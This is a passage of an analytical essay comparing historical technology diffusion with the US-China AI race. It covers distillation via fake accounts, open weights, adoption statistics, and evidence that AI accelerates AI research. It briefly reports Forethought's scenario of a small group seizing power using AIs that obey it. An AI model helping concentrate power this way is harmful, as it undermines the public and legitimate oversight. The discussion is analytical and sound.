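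About 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers moved to France between 1710 and 1800 anyway. One of them, the Jacobite soldier John Holker, settled in Rouen in 1751, brought over workers from his native Lancashire and introduced the spinning jenny to France. The French king made him a nobleman. Officials at British ports could hardly tell a skilled artisan from a labourer, and machines were no easier to stop. An informer told the Board of Trade in 1822 that smugglers hid machines in packages and sent them to Rye and elsewhere on the coast, from where fishermen took them across the Channel.

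In 1824, smugglers reportedly charged 15–20% to get a machine to northern France. Britain's ban on exporting machinery therefore worked roughly like an export tax of that size, which a buyer could afford if the machine was profitable enough. Parliament let artisans leave freely from 1824 but kept the machinery ban until 1843. The Board of Trade could license exceptions, and it refused only 10% of 2,098 applications. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, concludes from the Board's records that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce.

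The bans also did Britain some harm. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, began making textile machinery in Liège in 1807 and sold it to continental customers whom war and Napoleon's blockade had cut off from British suppliers. By the late 1830s the family firm employed over 2,000 people. In the 1824 debate, the president of the Board of Trade agreed that many artisans abroad would have come home if the law had not made them outlaws.

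Tacit skill spread more slowly than machines. From 1820, the French ironmaster Georges Dufaud hired Welsh puddlers, who stirred molten iron in a furnace to purify it. He later told a government inquiry that the Frenchmen he had trained, who started at 22 to 25, wasted more fuel and iron than the British. He expected their children to be as good as the British.

These leaks probably didn't cost Britain its lead. Lacemakers from Nottingham reputedly smuggled a machine to Calais in 1816, and by 1832 France and Belgium had about 2,000 lace machines, half as many as Britain had in 1829. Yet Nottingham dominated the trade until the mid-twentieth century, and Britain still led in most industries in 1870, 27 years after the last ban ended. The leaks helped Britain's neighbours use British methods, but those countries needed new industries of their own to overtake it.

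### How Japan learned to read about machines

People can't use written knowledge in a language they can't read. In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that 84% of technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. Someone who read only Arabic had 71 technical books to choose from, and someone who read only Chinese had not many more.

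Japan's government made technical knowledge available in Japanese within about 20 years. Japanese had no words for things like the telegraph, so translators had to agree on new ones. Staff of a government institute produced an English-Japanese dictionary in 1862 and a much larger one in 1871. At least 74% of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885 worked for the government. By 1890, there were more technical books in Japanese than in any language except English and French. Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports until 1883 and around 60% by the late 1890s.

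To test whether the books mattered, Juhász and colleagues measured how closely the wording of each industry's technical manuals resembled British patents from 1780 to 1852. The resemblance was close for textiles but not for charcoal making. Industries that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure had export growth 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity growth 1.2 points faster. This pattern appeared in Japan only from about 1890, once it had the books. On average, it did not appear in regions without technical books in their own language.

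The timing makes it hard to credit free trade, which began in 1858, or the reforms that followed the change of government in 1868. The effect of the books is harder to separate from that of Japan's new schools and universities, which the same government was building to train people to use the books. Juhász and colleagues describe written knowledge as possibly necessary but not sufficient, and the evidence supports that claim.

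For AI, the language barrier has almost disappeared, because Chinese researchers read English and language models can translate. Chinese companies therefore start with an advantage that Japan needed 20 years and a large public budget to build.

### How American AI methods reach Chinese companies

A company that keeps its methods secret can still reveal, by selling a product, that a problem can be solved. In Mokyr's account, part of the work of obtaining knowledge is finding out whether an answer exists at all, and a product launch removes that work. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other athletes ran soon after the first had shown it was possible. OpenAI did not publish how its reasoning model o1 worked, but several other companies had reasoning models within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting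 the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

Even a follower that learned a new method on the day of its release would need time to train a model with it. Epoch AI gives three months as an example. If that is right, leaks alone could not reduce the Chinese lag much below three months, because the American companies would keep advancing during the training run.

Knowledge also moves with people, through new jobs and gossip, and sometimes through theft. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers to benefit China. Stealing a finished model could do more damage. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model as large as Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. The thief would need only enough chips to run them, not the experienced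 operator that a smuggled lace machine required.

Anyone willing to wait a little can use open-weight models instead of resorting to theft. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its capabilities index. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, eight points would take about seven months, so the four-month figure may understate the gap. The newest models in the data are from May.

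The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so open weights mostly spread knowledge out of China, including to American companies. Knowledge leaks from American companies to China more through distillation than through open weights.

### How much does distillation matter?

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using fake accounts to collect answers from its Claude models and train their own models on them. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 4 billion tokens were enough to distill DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 into a smaller model.

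The results of distilling R1 show the power and limits of the method. In the table, active parameters are those a model uses for each token. AIME is a school mathematics competition, and GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
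| Medium student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Small student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

None of the students matched R1, and the smallest did little better on GPQA than the 25% it would get by guessing. Epoch AI guesses from cases like this that distillation narrows the compute gap several-fold. It considers the evidence patchy, since the savings vary greatly between tests and distilled models may do worse on tasks the tests don't cover.

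Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, thinks the amount of data MiniMax may have collected could meaningfully improve a model. But he argues that reasoning well across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, which a company can't get from another model's answers. Anthropic's figures are consistent with his argument: DeepSeek's exchanges were about 1% of MiniMax's, yet DeepSeek's models have been among China's strongest. However, Anthropic could count only exchanges from the accounts it detected, and the companies may have distilled other models too.

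Distillation therefore probably shortens Chinese companies' lag without giving them a way to take the lead. American companies could make distillation less effective by keeping their best models to themselves or limiting them to selected customers, as Anthropic initially did with Mythos Preview, but they would lose sales.

### What a leader learns from others

Mokyr uses "useful knowledge" to mean both what people know about nature and the techniques they use to exploit it. Inventors who understand why a technique works waste less time on dead ends. A society's knowledge is everything its members know between them, and no individual knows more than a small part of it. Knowledge that becomes too hard to reach is effectively lost.

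In seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Europe, scholars in different countries exchanged letters, published their findings and checked one another's work in a network they called the Republic of Letters. Britain relied on this network and on continental inventors, even while it tried to stop its own artisans from leaving. Gas lighting, chlorine bleaching and the Jacquard loom all came from the Continent, though Britain was the first to use them widely. Without foreign ideas, Britain would have had a smaller industrial revolution.

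A technique can vanish when too few people understand it. In the 1090s the Chinese official Su Song completed a water-driven astronomical clock tower in Kaifeng, the Song capital. Invaders from the north captured the city in 1127 and took the clock away, but could not keep it running. Song officials in the south tried to build another and failed. Su Song's illustrated book about the clock survived, but it was not enough without the few people who had known how to make the machine work.

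### The "collective brain" and the dispute over Tasmania

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that larger populations produce more technology, because more people have ideas and everyone can use each idea. He tested this on regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the largest region, Eurasia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed in order of size by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This fits his argument well, but it is one comparison of a few regions that also differed in many other ways.

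Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, explains how a group could even lose techniques. In his model, each learner in a group of N people copies the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck or experiment. Average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(ln N + 0.577),

where α is how much a typical copy loses and β is how much copies vary. A harder skill has a higher α. A group keeps a skill only if N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577), which is about 620 people when α/β is 7 and about 1,670 when it is 8. A group of 1,000 would therefore improve the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one.

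Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which the sea cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds more. Tasmanian bone tools had grown rarer over thousands of years and disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

Critics dispute both the facts and the mechanism. According to a review cited in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but still made canoes, clothes and stone tools, which were more complex. That is nearly the opposite of what the model predicts. In the citing paper's experiment, paper planes improved over the generations when builders saw one earlier design but not when they saw two or four, perhaps because they had too much to remember.

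Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that other experiments support the model, and that population size should be measured by how many people share information, not how many live in a place. The distinction is reasonable but makes the theory harder to test, because nobody recorded how much prehistoric groups learned from one another. Some comparisons do support the theory. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found that, among 40 farming and herding societies, the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits.

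The Tasmanian evidence is too weak to show that isolation makes societies lose complex techniques. Even if Henrich is right about Tasmania, the losses took thousands of years. There is better support for the general idea that new techniques come from many connected people combining what they know. No historical case clearly shows a leader losing first place because its network shrank. For example, the lack of technical books in Chinese in 1870 helps explain why China had trouble catching up, but by then it had long been behind.

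### Where AI researchers train and work

American AI depends heavily on people from other countries. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. One reason they stay is that American companies pay more.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reported that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. Delays in recording moves may exaggerate the most recent fall. In September 2025 the US government also introduced a $100,000 fee for new petitions for H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use. Mokyr warned in his Nobel lecture that scientists will go elsewhere if immigration policy makes a country less welcoming.

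China depends less than it once did on the United States to train its AI researchers. A 2025 study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston at Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had studied or worked in the United States. Keeping Chinese students out of American universities would therefore do little to stop Chinese companies from hiring good researchers, but it would deprive American companies of Chinese graduates, who usually stay in the United States.

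China is also trying to keep its researchers at home. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. This resembles Britain's ban on artisans emigrating, except that Britain was the technological leader and China is behind.

### Does secrecy slow the leader?

American AI companies publish much less than they used to. OpenAI disclosed the size of GPT-3 in 2020 but withheld the size, training data and training method of GPT-4 in 2023. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back some strategically important papers for six months.

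Henrich's formula gives a rough idea of how much complete secrecy could slow progress. Suppose 10,000 researchers learn from one another and α/β is 8, an invented value. If a quarter of them left, progress would slow by about 16%. If they all stayed but were split among three companies that shared nothing, progress in each company would slow by about 61%. The formula describes people copying a craft, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that secrecy between companies can slow progress more than losing researchers does.

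Real companies share a lot of knowledge without meaning to. Californian courts refuse to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so researchers carry what they know from one San Francisco company to another. The American companies therefore probably lose much less than 61% to secrecy, though nobody has measured the loss.

Whether this slowdown is worth accepting depends on how much Chinese companies copy, as does the harm from political resistance. If they kept their own pace, a 10% slowdown in American progress would erase three extra months of lead in 30 months. If they mostly copy, the longer lead would last.

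Chinese companies that release open-weight models can build on one another's work, which partly makes up for having less compute. They may not keep their models open, however. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases. The closer Chinese companies get to the frontier, the more they could lose by letting competitors download their best models.

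## Does leadership go to the inventor or to the widest user?

Secrecy about a technique is most useful if a country gains mainly by having it first. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that using a technique widely matters more. He tests two theories of how one great power overtakes another during an industrial revolution.

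In the leading-sector theory, a country pulls ahead by dominating a fast-growing new industry early and collecting the profits before others can copy it. In the theory Ding prefers, a country pulls ahead by spreading a general-purpose technology through more industries than its rivals do, whoever invented it.

| | Leading-sector theory | General-purpose theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the advantage appears | Early, while the industry is new | Late, often after decades |
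| Where it comes from | A near-monopoly on innovation | Faster and wider use |
| Which industries grow | A few | Many |
| Which skills matter most | Those of top researchers | Those of a broad base of engineers |

The history of electricity, as the economist Paul David told it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), helps explain the long wait. American cities had power stations from the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in the country's factories in 1899 and about half in 1919. Many factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The big savings came when each machine had its own motor and engineers could rearrange the building around the flow of work. Thousands of ordinary factories had to make this change, which took many competent engineers.

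Ding measures success by productivity across a large economy, which is not quite the same as technological leadership. However, a country that uses a technology widely also gets more chances to improve it.

### Three industrial revolutions

Britain dominated cotton between 1780 and 1840, but Ding attributes the country's rise to machinery that spread through many trades. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, describes how British trade associations connected engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs. Mechanics' institutes taught workers at night. This fits Kelly and colleagues' finding that English industry grew fastest in counties with many skilled mechanics.

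For 1870 to 1914, the leading-sector theory would favour Germany, whose companies made more than four fifths of the world's synthetic dyes by the end of the period. The United States passed Britain instead. Ding argues that Americans applied basic chemical processes in more industries, helped by the new profession of chemical engineering. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology started a degree course in the subject in 1888, and its graduates could design plants for making paper, sugar or petrol.

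Chemical engineering is an awkward example because chemical engineers settled on a general method, which breaks any process into steps such as distilling and drying, only around 1915, when the United States was already ahead. Machine tools, which cut metal parts precisely enough to be interchangeable, are better evidence because they had spread from gun factories to makers of sewing machines and bicycles well before 1900.

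Ding uses Japan between 1960 and 2000 as his negative case. Japan's electronics companies were successful, but computers spread faster and further through the American economy, especially in services, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

David Kang, one of the reviewers, thinks Japan was too small to catch up. Ding replies that Japan's income per head peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total output at 71%. These figures can't use the same prices. Japan had about half as many people as America, so 85% of American income per head would give it only about 43% of American output. Kang is therefore right about Japan's size. But a small country can still lead in technique, as the Dutch did. A large country can also have the biggest economy without leading in technique. Kang points out that China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of American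 income per head to match America's total output.

### What can three cases show?

Germany and Japan are good evidence that dominating an important new industry is not enough for general leadership, but weaker evidence for Ding's alternative, that leadership goes to the widest user. A country that uses the best machines in most of its industries is productive almost by definition, and a large home market or good schools could have caused both the wide use and the productivity. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen wish Ding had specified in advance which training institutions work, rather than inferring it from who succeeded. His book includes a test on a wider group of countries, but that test links software training to the use of computers, not to leadership.

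We can't tell from the two winners whether leadership goes to the widest user or the biggest inventor either. By Buera and colleagues' count, the lead in invention passed from Britain to the United States at about the same time. Ding himself accepts that the ability to invent and the ability to use inventions widely often go together.

The Soviet Union separates invention from wide use more clearly. *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), a short essay by Ding published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, cites a comparison of countries in nine fields. The Soviet Union did best at pioneering innovations and worst at adopting them throughout the economy. Its productivity growth was slowing by the 1970s, despite the heavy research spending that Frey describes.

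None of Ding's cases shows a country taking first place by using other people's inventions while inventing little itself. Japan comes closest, but it did not reach the American level. Wide use therefore looks necessary for lasting leadership, but probably not sufficient.

Daniel Drezner argues that the theory is hard to use for forecasting because people can identify a general-purpose technology reliably only in hindsight. Ding answers that researchers can look for early signs, for example by counting how many kinds of patent mention a technology. The problem is less serious for AI, because people already use the same models for programming, customer service and scientific research. The long delay is a harder problem, because if wide use takes decades to bring benefits, no forecast for 2030 can test the theory.

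### Does China have a diffusion deficit?

In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) argued that most assessments of China put too much weight on its ability to produce new inventions. He says a country has a diffusion deficit when it is much better at inventing than at spreading what it invents. An international index of access to information technology ranked China 83rd, 67 places behind the United States. In 2020–21, China had 29 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and the United States had 159. Ding uses the presence of such a researcher as a rough test of whether a university can train average AI engineers.

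The university count doesn't reflect how many students each university trains, and it predates the current boom. Newer Chinese figures look much better. By December 2025, 89.6% of major industrial firms had made digital upgrades, according to Xinhua's *China's manufacturing digital drive reaches mass adoption stage* (2026). But the figure comes from a government institute, and an "upgrade" could be anything from a few sensors to a rebuilt production line.

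For AI itself, the best American data come from a government survey of firms. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that 17–20% of firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. These firms are larger than average. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, put the share at 18% of firms but 32% when weighted by employment. By August, about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*.

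Much of the rise in these figures since November 2025 comes from a change in the survey question. That month, the Census Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, rather than only in producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026). Under the older wording, 4.6% of firms reported using AI at the start of 2024 and 10% in September 2025, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group.

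Chinese figures for AI use by firms are higher but not comparable. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) quotes a minister as saying that more than 30% of manufacturers above a certain size were using AI at the end of 2025. Yicai's *Fewer Than One in 10 Chinese Firms Translate AI Adoption Into Productivity* reports a survey by the consultancy Accenture in which 46% of Chinese firms used generative AI but only 9% got significant value from it. Such surveys usually reach large companies. Reuters' *China leads world in generative AI adoption, underscoring country’s progress* covered a 2024 survey in which 83% of Chinese decision-makers and 65% of American ones said they used generative AI, while the Census figure for American firms that year was nearer 5%.

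China and the United States may be about level in individual AI use. China Innovation Watch concludes that China is behind, but it compares users as a share of China's whole population, including children and pensioners (42.8% in December 2025), with users as a share of working-age Americans (54.6%). China has about 960 million people aged 15 to 64, so its rate would be 63% if all 602 million users were in that age group. Some users are younger or older, so the actual working-age rate is lower.

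China is also using AI much more intensively than before. It used over 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up more than 40% since the end of 2025, according to TechNode's *China authority says daily AI token usage exceeds 140 trillion in March* (2026). At that pace, usage would nearly quadruple in a year. But a few companies running agents all day could account for much of the increase, so it is poor evidence that AI use is widespread.

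Some early Chinese adoption did not last. In 2025 hospitals and local governments bought "all-in-one machines", computers with DeepSeek's models already installed, which went from fashionable to obsolete in four months. *China's Compute Year in Review*, in Ding's ChinAI newsletter, reports that some of the machines ran only smaller distilled models and were hard to update without new hardware.

On this evidence, China may still have a diffusion deficit in AI, but it is probably smaller than Ding's older figures imply. The Wire China reported lower adoption in China than in the United States but warned that downloads of open models make usage hard to measure. In 2025, Ding still considered the United States well placed to win the diffusion race.

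A small difference in the speed of diffusion can matter more than the current American lead in models. Suppose AI use follows the same S-shaped curve in two countries, but the follower starts six months later and moves along the curve 20% faster. AI use in the follower would overtake use in the leader three years after the leader started.

### Fewer computer science students

In Ding's theory, the American advantage rests on a broad supply of engineers, and that supply may shrink. Over the two years to fall 2026, enrolment in computer and information science fell by 18% among undergraduates and 27% among graduate students. The undergraduate decline is speeding up, with a fall of more than 12% in fall 2026 after an implied fall of about 7% the year before. Business Standard reported these National Student Clearinghouse figures in "Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as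 AI takes jobs" (October 2026).

The effect will be slow, because students who start now will mostly graduate around 2030 and the United States already has many engineers. Enrolment had also been growing unusually fast before it fell. But if the lower numbers persist, Ding's theory implies that they matter more than a few months' lead in models. Ding also warns against turning away Chinese students.

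The decline would do less damage if adopting AI no longer took much technical training. Anthropic analysed 400,000 sessions with its coding tool and found that subject knowledge mattered more than programming skill, according to *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots*, a DeepLearning.AI news digest. Anthropic sells the tool, and the people who chose it may not be typical. Still, if an accountant can now automate a task that once needed a programmer, the number of computer science graduates becomes a worse measure of a country's ability to spread AI.

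### American companies that use Chinese models

A country can use AI widely without making the models it uses. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees complained that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (The Record, "US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen").

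Price is a large part of the attraction. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, compared two models with the same score on the Artificial Analysis index in January 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. Many customers also don't need the best model. The economist Jason Furman, interviewed in *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), compared frontier models to cars that can reach 500 miles an hour, which matters to racing drivers but not to most people. He made an exception for cybersecurity and military uses, where second best may not work.

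The two theories suggest opposite responses to American companies' use of free Chinese models. Under the leading-sector theory, these companies are handing an important industry to China, even though a developer earns nothing directly when someone runs its free model. Under the general-purpose theory, they are getting cheaper AI into more of the American economy, and banning the models would slow them down.

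Luong offers a reason to worry about Chinese models even under the second theory, because wide use helps the developer improve them. Alibaba's Qwen models already have more than 100,000 derivatives on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and Chinese factories and robots could supply data that American companies lack. The factory argument is stronger, because a company can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending anything back to the developer. But Luong does not measure how much either kind of feedback has improved a model.

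American companies would also depend on China to keep releasing new versions. In 2026 Beijing was reportedly considering restrictions on exporting advanced models, though Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says leaders of Chinese companies reported no government pressure to close their models. A downloaded model would keep working after a ban but would soon be out of date.

### Will AI spread faster than electricity did?

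The decades-long delay Ding describes may not apply to AI. Factories had to buy motors and rebuild to use electricity, while most offices already have everything they need to use a chatbot. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread.

Measured adoption supports part of this. If the narrower Census measure follows an S-shaped curve, the logarithm of the ratio of users to non-users rises at a constant rate. That rate was about 0.5 a year when adoption went from 4.6% to 10% in 20 months. At the same rate, adoption would rise from 18% of American firms at the end of 2025 to half by the end of 2028. AI would then have taken about five years to go from 5% to half, compared with about 20 years for factory electricity. However, the curve implies 21% by May 2026, and the Census Bureau's highest reading up to then was 20%.

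The comparison also overstates AI adoption relative to electrification, because a firm that uses a chatbot once a fortnight counts as an adopter, whereas the electricity figures measure the share of factory power that came from electric motors. Individuals have adopted AI faster than firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Jeffrey Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people were using generative AI for work by November 2025.

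Productivity has risen much less than AI use. In "The AI Boom's Two Engines" (November 2026), Furman called the signs of a productivity gain from AI "debatable and not large". Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30% (MIT Sloan, "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?", September 2026). Companies still have to review the code, decide what to build and persuade customers to use it, which resembles the slow reorganization of factories around electricity. These measurements may understate future gains because agents that can finish a day's work by themselves are very new.

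If such agents eventually do the engineering needed to install AI in other companies, the number of trained people will stop being the main limit on its spread, and the supply of chips to run the agents could become the limit instead. The United States would then lose much of the advantage Ding sees in its universities but gain a larger one from its data centers. Luong cites estimates that four American companies made at least $350 billion in AI capital investments in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers, though another estimate put total Chinese spending as high as $98 billion.

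## Could AI that improves AI make a lead permanent?

Agents that can install AI in other companies might also do the research that improves the next model. This is the strongest reason to think that earlier technological leaders are a poor guide to AI, because none of them could automate invention. They relied on human inventors, who emigrated, chose safer careers or lost political fights with people who disliked their inventions. If a model can do an inventor's work, the country with the best models can run as many copies as its chips allow and use them to design better models.

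Older technologies also helped to sustain or improve themselves. Steam engines drained the mines that supplied their coal, and machine tools made better machine tools. But a person had to think of each improvement, and Britain in 1870 could not use its lead in steam to gain more people who understood electricity.

### The equation for producing ideas

The usual equation for the production of ideas comes from the economist Charles Jones. A simple version for an AI company is

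g = k·E·A^(−β),

where A is the company's algorithmic efficiency, g the rate at which A grows, E the research effort and k a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Its inverse, r = 1/β, is the return to research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles when a company doubles all the research effort it has ever made.

AI research needs both labour and chips for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is labour and C is the compute available for research.

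If people do the research, L grows only as fast as the company can hire, but if AI does it, L grows with A. This is because a company that doubles its efficiency can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. With compute held fixed, g is then proportional to A^(0.55 − β). If β is below 0.55, which means r is above about 1.8, each improvement brings the next one sooner. If β is higher, the growing AI workforce can't keep up with the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress slows unless the company buys more chips.

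Now suppose two countries have equal compute and one is six months ahead. Suppose also that AI does all the research, neither country copies the other, and the first doubling of efficiency takes eight months. The follower always reaches each level of efficiency six months after the leader. The table shows the leader's efficiency as a multiple of the follower's.

| Time since the start | r = 1.45 (each doubling takes 10% longer) | r = 1.8 (steady doublings) | r = 2.5 (each doubling takes 10% less time) |
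|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 4 years | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 years | 1.4 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| 6 years | 1.3 | 1.7 | 40 |

The same head start shrinks, holds steady or grows depending on r. When r is 2.5, efficiency doubles so fast that it would become infinite after six years and eight months. Some physical limit has to stop the process before then, and the follower would reach the same limit six months after the leader. The loop alone therefore gives the leader a huge advantage for only a short time. To make the advantage permanent, the leader would have to use that time to stop the follower or to take something the follower can't copy.

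Unequal compute changes this result. In the equation, chips both run the AI researchers and test their ideas, so a country with half the chips moves through the same levels at half the speed, and its lag in months keeps growing. That would favour the United States, whose companies already have far more compute than Chinese ones. But the Chinese lag has shrunk slightly since 2023, so either the feedback loop is still weak or copying makes up for most of its effect.

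### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Economic size is one thing that a leader might try to make permanent. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, starts from the fact that countries growing at the same steady rate keep the same relative sizes. Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, an economy could turn its output into more workers, which would produce more output, and growth would speed up. Forethought represents this with

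Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output. Under this equation the bigger economy always grows faster. A country that starts with 60% of world output has 86% by the time its own output has grown tenfold, and 98% after a hundredfold. Most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much, as Forethought acknowledges.

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution. An eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies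 together already have more than half.

No country can make advanced chips alone, so cutting off trade would be expensive. In Forethought's example, every country's output temporarily falls to a third of its previous level, but the leader still produces more than half of the world's output. If economies are doubling every year or faster, the leader soon recovers. It could also threaten to cut off trade to negotiate better terms, or reduce trade gradually.

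The strongest objection is that technology spreads, and Forethought takes this one more seriously. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. An American model might teach workers in a German factory to build robots, and then both the robots and the means of making more would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid some of its companies' most profitable sales. Forethought concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls to keep authoritarian countries behind. Another is a small group that seizes power and runs the government with AIs that obey it.

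Members of such a bloc might also fear the precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country could prevent the problem by using its government's power over its regions.

A lead in output would still end when technology reached its limits and other countries caught up, unless the leader had claimed resources in the meantime. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country with 90% of world output could claim a similar share of the energy that doesn't and keep it permanently. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could claim more than 60%.

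This is a careful argument, though its author calls it speculative. Its weakest step is the idea that a leader could keep its technology from spreading. Britain, the example of a country that rose quickly, could not keep its machines and skills at home even with laws against exporting them. An AI leader would have better surveillance tools than Britain had, but it would also have far more valuable products to sell.

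### How much does AI speed up AI research today?

The best public evidence on whether AI speeds up its own improvement comes from one company, Anthropic. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models.

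Outsiders can't check the 80%. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The redactions are a sign that Anthropic thinks its methods could leak.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, converted METR's figures into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. If nobody deliberately slows down, they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning a system that a company would rather have than a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually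 all tasks before 2028.

Their methods give a wider range of dates than the headline suggests. Extrapolating the recent trend in research judgment gives the second half of 2027, while extrapolating employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when limited to runs that match METR's figure. Every method relies heavily on one year of data from one company.

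Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress takes roughly a tenfold increase in researchers' output. Progress comes from growing training compute as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up ideas sooner, which raises the figure to roughly ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. This is encouragingly close to the estimate, but people often overestimate how much a tool helps them.

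Tadepalli doubts the 80% figure. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a company whose researchers have more ideas to test would also buy more compute for experiments. Allowing for that, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. If that is right, a lead could be shorter, because much of the speed-up came from spending that a rival with enough money and chips could match.

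### A test without human researchers

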